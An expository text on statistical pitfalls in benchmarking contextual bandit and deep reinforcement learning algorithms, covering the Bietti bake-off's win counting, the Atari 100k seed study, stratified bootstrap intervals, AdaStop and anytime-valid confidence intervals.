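The largest comparison of this kind is *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* by Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018). They turned 533 labelled datasets into contextual bandit problems by treating each label as an action and revealing only the loss of the chosen action. Most of the datasets came from OpenML, a public collection that covers medical, text, sensor and other data. Every algorithm ran on the same shuffled order of examples and was scored by its progressive validation loss, the average loss over the full pass through the data.

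For datasets where each loss is 0 or 1, they defined a significant win. If algorithms a and b have losses pₐ and p_b on n examples, a wins when

(p_b − pₐ) / √( pₐ(1 − pₐ)/n + p_b(1 − p_b)/n ) > 1.645

On 1,000 examples, a loss of 0.20 is a significant win over 0.24 but falls just short of one over 0.23. The printed formula for a significant win has the two losses reversed, which would give the win to the higher loss. For each pair of algorithms, the main tables report the number of significant wins minus the number of significant losses. Bietti and colleagues preferred this to averaging losses because the relative performance of two methods often changed a great deal from one dataset to the next, so an average describes few of the datasets.

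RegCB, a UCB-style method that picks the action with the lowest plausible loss, did best overall. The greedy algorithm came a surprisingly close second, probably because variation in the contexts already led it to try different actions. On 330 datasets held out from tuning, RegCB's margin over greedy was only 7. If two algorithms were equally good everywhere and the test had its nominal error rate, each would still win about 16 datasets by chance, and the margin would typically differ from zero by about 6. RegCB and greedy were therefore effectively tied. RegCB's margin of 68 over ε-greedy is far outside that range.

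The test's n is the number of rounds in a run, so it measures the noise in one run's average loss but not how much that loss varies between runs, which matters when regret is skewed. On RCV1, a collection of news articles, Bietti and colleagues reshuffled the data ten times and found a standard error of 0.010 for greedy, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.03 between runs. For 100,000 examples, the test's formula would give a noise of about 0.001. Greedy could therefore win significantly on one shuffle and lose significantly on another. On a web-search ranking dataset from Yahoo, the standard deviation between shuffles was only about 0.001, so the problem doesn't arise on every dataset.

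Tuning also changed the ranking. In the comparison on held-out datasets, the researchers fixed most settings in advance and adjusted only the learning rate for each dataset. RegCB then beat Cover-NU, which explores using several deliberately different policies, by 26. When they chose every setting separately for each of 530 datasets, Cover-NU beat RegCB by 37 and greedy by 93. They interpret these results as showing each method's best potential, but note that Cover-NU had the most settings to choose from and greedy had few. Some of the reversal may therefore come from the selection bias described above, and the table alone can't separate that bias from a real difference in potential.

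*Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2020) repeated the method on 516 of the datasets to test a new algorithm, AdaCB. RegCB beat AdaCB by 20 overall, but AdaCB beat RegCB by 21 on datasets with at least three actions. AdaCB must therefore have lost by 41 on the remaining datasets, about 400 of them, which have only two actions. Which algorithm wins the benchmark thus depends on how many easy two-action datasets OpenML contains. Foster and colleagues also chose each algorithm's settings using the same loss they reported. They tried 36 combinations for AdaCB and 12 for SquareCB, its closest relative. All of them ran on the same shuffle, which should limit the bias.

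A margin of 20 can come from 20 wins and no losses or from 150 wins and 130 losses, so it helps to report both numbers. Sharaf and Daumé (2019), in *Meta-Learning for Contextual Bandit Exploration*, did so for their method, Mêlée, which won on 147 of 300 datasets against its strongest rival, lost on 124 and tied on 29. They also plotted a profile across datasets, scaling rewards so that the worst algorithm on each dataset scored 0 and the best scored 1. Mêlée had the highest reward on more than 40% of datasets, against about 30% for the rival, but fell behind it at the lower end of the scale. Adding one very poor algorithm to the comparison would push all the other scores towards 1.

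More recently, *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) used 100 datasets with ten seeds each and counted 43 significant wins and 33 losses against greedy. The wins came on larger problems, where the product of features and actions averaged 421, compared with 152 for the losses. Other papers have kept the conversion but used fewer datasets from the collection. *Eigen Memory Trees* (2022) used 206 datasets and plotted the difference on each, sorted by size, which shows both the number of wins and losses and their magnitude. *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits* (2026) used 18, all fairly small, because of limited computing.

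### The Atari 100k study

Deep reinforcement learning had the opposite problem, with few runs on each of many tasks. The Atari 100k benchmark, which Agarwal and colleagues studied in 2021, gives an agent two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Researchers usually averaged the runs for each game, then reported the median of those averages as their main result.

Agarwal and colleagues ran each of five algorithms 100 times, drew many sets of 3 to 100 runs from the results, and recomputed the median for each set. The spread of those medians shows how much a published median could have varied with different seeds. Several published medians were well above or below the expected value. Those point estimates ranked the algorithm OTR above DER, but the larger sample suggests the reverse. Many in the field believed that 20 or 30 runs were enough, but the confidence intervals for the median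 were still wide at 50 runs, and Agarwal and colleagues estimated that closer to 50 to 100 were needed.

Some of the rankings were doubtful for reasons unrelated to seeds. The published scores for CURL, another of the five algorithms, came from a procedure that involved taking the maximum over several evaluations. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its results were far above CURL's published ones. Taking a maximum introduces the same selection effect as tuning on the reported runs.

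Other benchmarks gave similar results. On six simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to improve on. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, the probability of improvement was 40% to 50% for one claimed advance and 50% to 70% for several others. On a longer Atari benchmark, the algorithms ranked differently by median than by interquartile mean.

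### The stratified bootstrap, and its use for bandits

When 50 runs aren't feasible, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap. Unlike an ordinary bootstrap, it resamples each game's N runs separately before computing the summary over all games. Each resample therefore contains exactly N runs of every game, so the interval reflects variation between runs but not between games.

With five runs on each of 26 games, the interval is computed from 130 scores, and errors on different games partly cancel. In tests on Atari 100k, the intervals covered the true value about as often as they should with ten runs per game, but were too narrow with three, partly because the bootstrap in effect divides by N, the number of runs per game, instead of N − 1 when it estimates the spread.

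Less of this advice applies to classical bandits, where a researcher can do 10,000 runs per problem and report each problem separately. It fits better when the learner is a neural network or a language model and each run is expensive. Pooling runs across problems also helps to detect failures. If an algorithm fails in 2% of runs on each of 20 problems, five runs on one problem have about a 10% chance of including a failure, while five runs on each of the 20 problems have about an 87% chance. But the pooled runs give little information about which problems the algorithm is likely to fail on.

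The interval also applies only to the problems in the benchmark. If those problems are a random sample from a larger population, the program can resample problems as well as runs, which gives a wider interval that applies to the whole population. Resampling ten hand-picked instances would be hard to interpret because they aren't a random sample from any population.

A performance profile suits bandit regret because it shows the upper tail as the part of the curve that approaches 100% slowly. One extreme run, however large its regret, shifts the curve's height by at most 1/N, where N is the total number of runs. This makes the curve stable, but readers have to judge the size of extreme regrets from how far the tail extends along the horizontal axis, preferably a logarithmic one.

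### Adding runs until the comparison is settled

A researcher can add runs until the answer is clear instead of fixing the number in advance, but ordinary significance tests are unsafe for this. If two algorithms are identical and the researcher tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of runs, the chance of finding a "significant" difference at least once is about 14%.

AdaStop corrects for checking the results after each batch of runs. Mathieu and colleagues built it for deep reinforcement learning after surveying the papers at a major 2022 conference. Of the 18 that used the MuJoCo robot simulator, 11 had three to five runs and only three had more than ten. AdaStop uses a permutation test, which pools the two algorithms' results, splits them into two groups in every possible way, and counts the splits that give a difference at least as large as the real one. It spreads the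 allowed error over the planned number of batches. When there are more than two algorithms, it also controls the chance of finding any false difference.

In one comparison, five runs were enough to distinguish the SAC algorithm from PPO on a simulated running robot. On a hopping robot, ten runs were enough to distinguish SAC from two other algorithms, but SAC and PPO were still indistinguishable after the maximum of 30.

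AdaStop's exact guarantee concerns whether two distributions are the same. For a difference in means, it relies on finite variance and a large enough sample, and Mathieu and colleagues advise planning for at least 30 runs. Suppose a researcher compares algorithms A and B in six batches of five runs with a total error rate of 5%, so each batch gets 0.83%. Ten results can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways. If all of A's runs beat all of B's, only 2 of those splits are as extreme, or 0.79%, which is below the first batch's limit. A has no failure in its first five runs 90% of the time. In those cases AdaStop stops after the first batch and labels A "most likely better", although A's expected regret is higher. The distributions do differ, but the test stopped before the sample could show anything about the means.

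The finite-variance assumption technically holds for any bandit benchmark, because the horizon caps regret. But if the probability that regret exceeds x falls roughly as 1/x, the normal approximation for mean regret may need about as many runs as there are rounds.

*Visual tests using several safe confidence intervals* (Mathieu, 2025) assumes instead that results lie within a known range. The method can be pictured as a gambler who bets against a candidate value z for the mean, choosing each stake before seeing the next result. If z is the true mean, the bets are fair or worse, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α times its starting amount is at most α. The confidence interval contains every z for which the gambler's money has not yet reached that amount. The interval is valid at all sample sizes simultaneously, so researchers can check it after every run. They add runs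 until two algorithms' intervals no longer overlap, or until both fit inside a range they consider small enough to call the algorithms equal.

Mathieu tried it on a bandit problem with three arms that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.6, 0.85 and 0.9, over 1,000 rounds. The program did 16 runs at a time, always for the algorithm with the widest interval among those with unsettled comparisons. It treated algorithms within 10 payouts of each other as equal, which is the average loss from pulling the second-best arm instead of the best about 200 times. The stated bounds were 8.8% on the probability of finding a difference between equal algorithms and 20% on the probability of missing a real one. These bounds apply to one pair of algorithms, with no correction for multiple comparisons.

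The intervals were for total reward, which can range from 0 to 1,000. Pseudo-regret on the same problem ranges from 0 to 300 and does not include reward noise, so it should need fewer runs.

The known range protects this test from being misled by algorithm A. If regret can be as high as 2,000, each bet has to be small enough to survive a run that bad. At α = 0.1, A's interval then excludes 60 only after at least 300 runs at 40 without a failure, which happens in about one of 400 attempts. Small bets also mean that well-behaved algorithms need many runs. Separating two whose regrets differ by 5 would take at least 1,200 runs each, even if neither varied at all, and ten times as many at ten times the horizon if the difference stayed the same.
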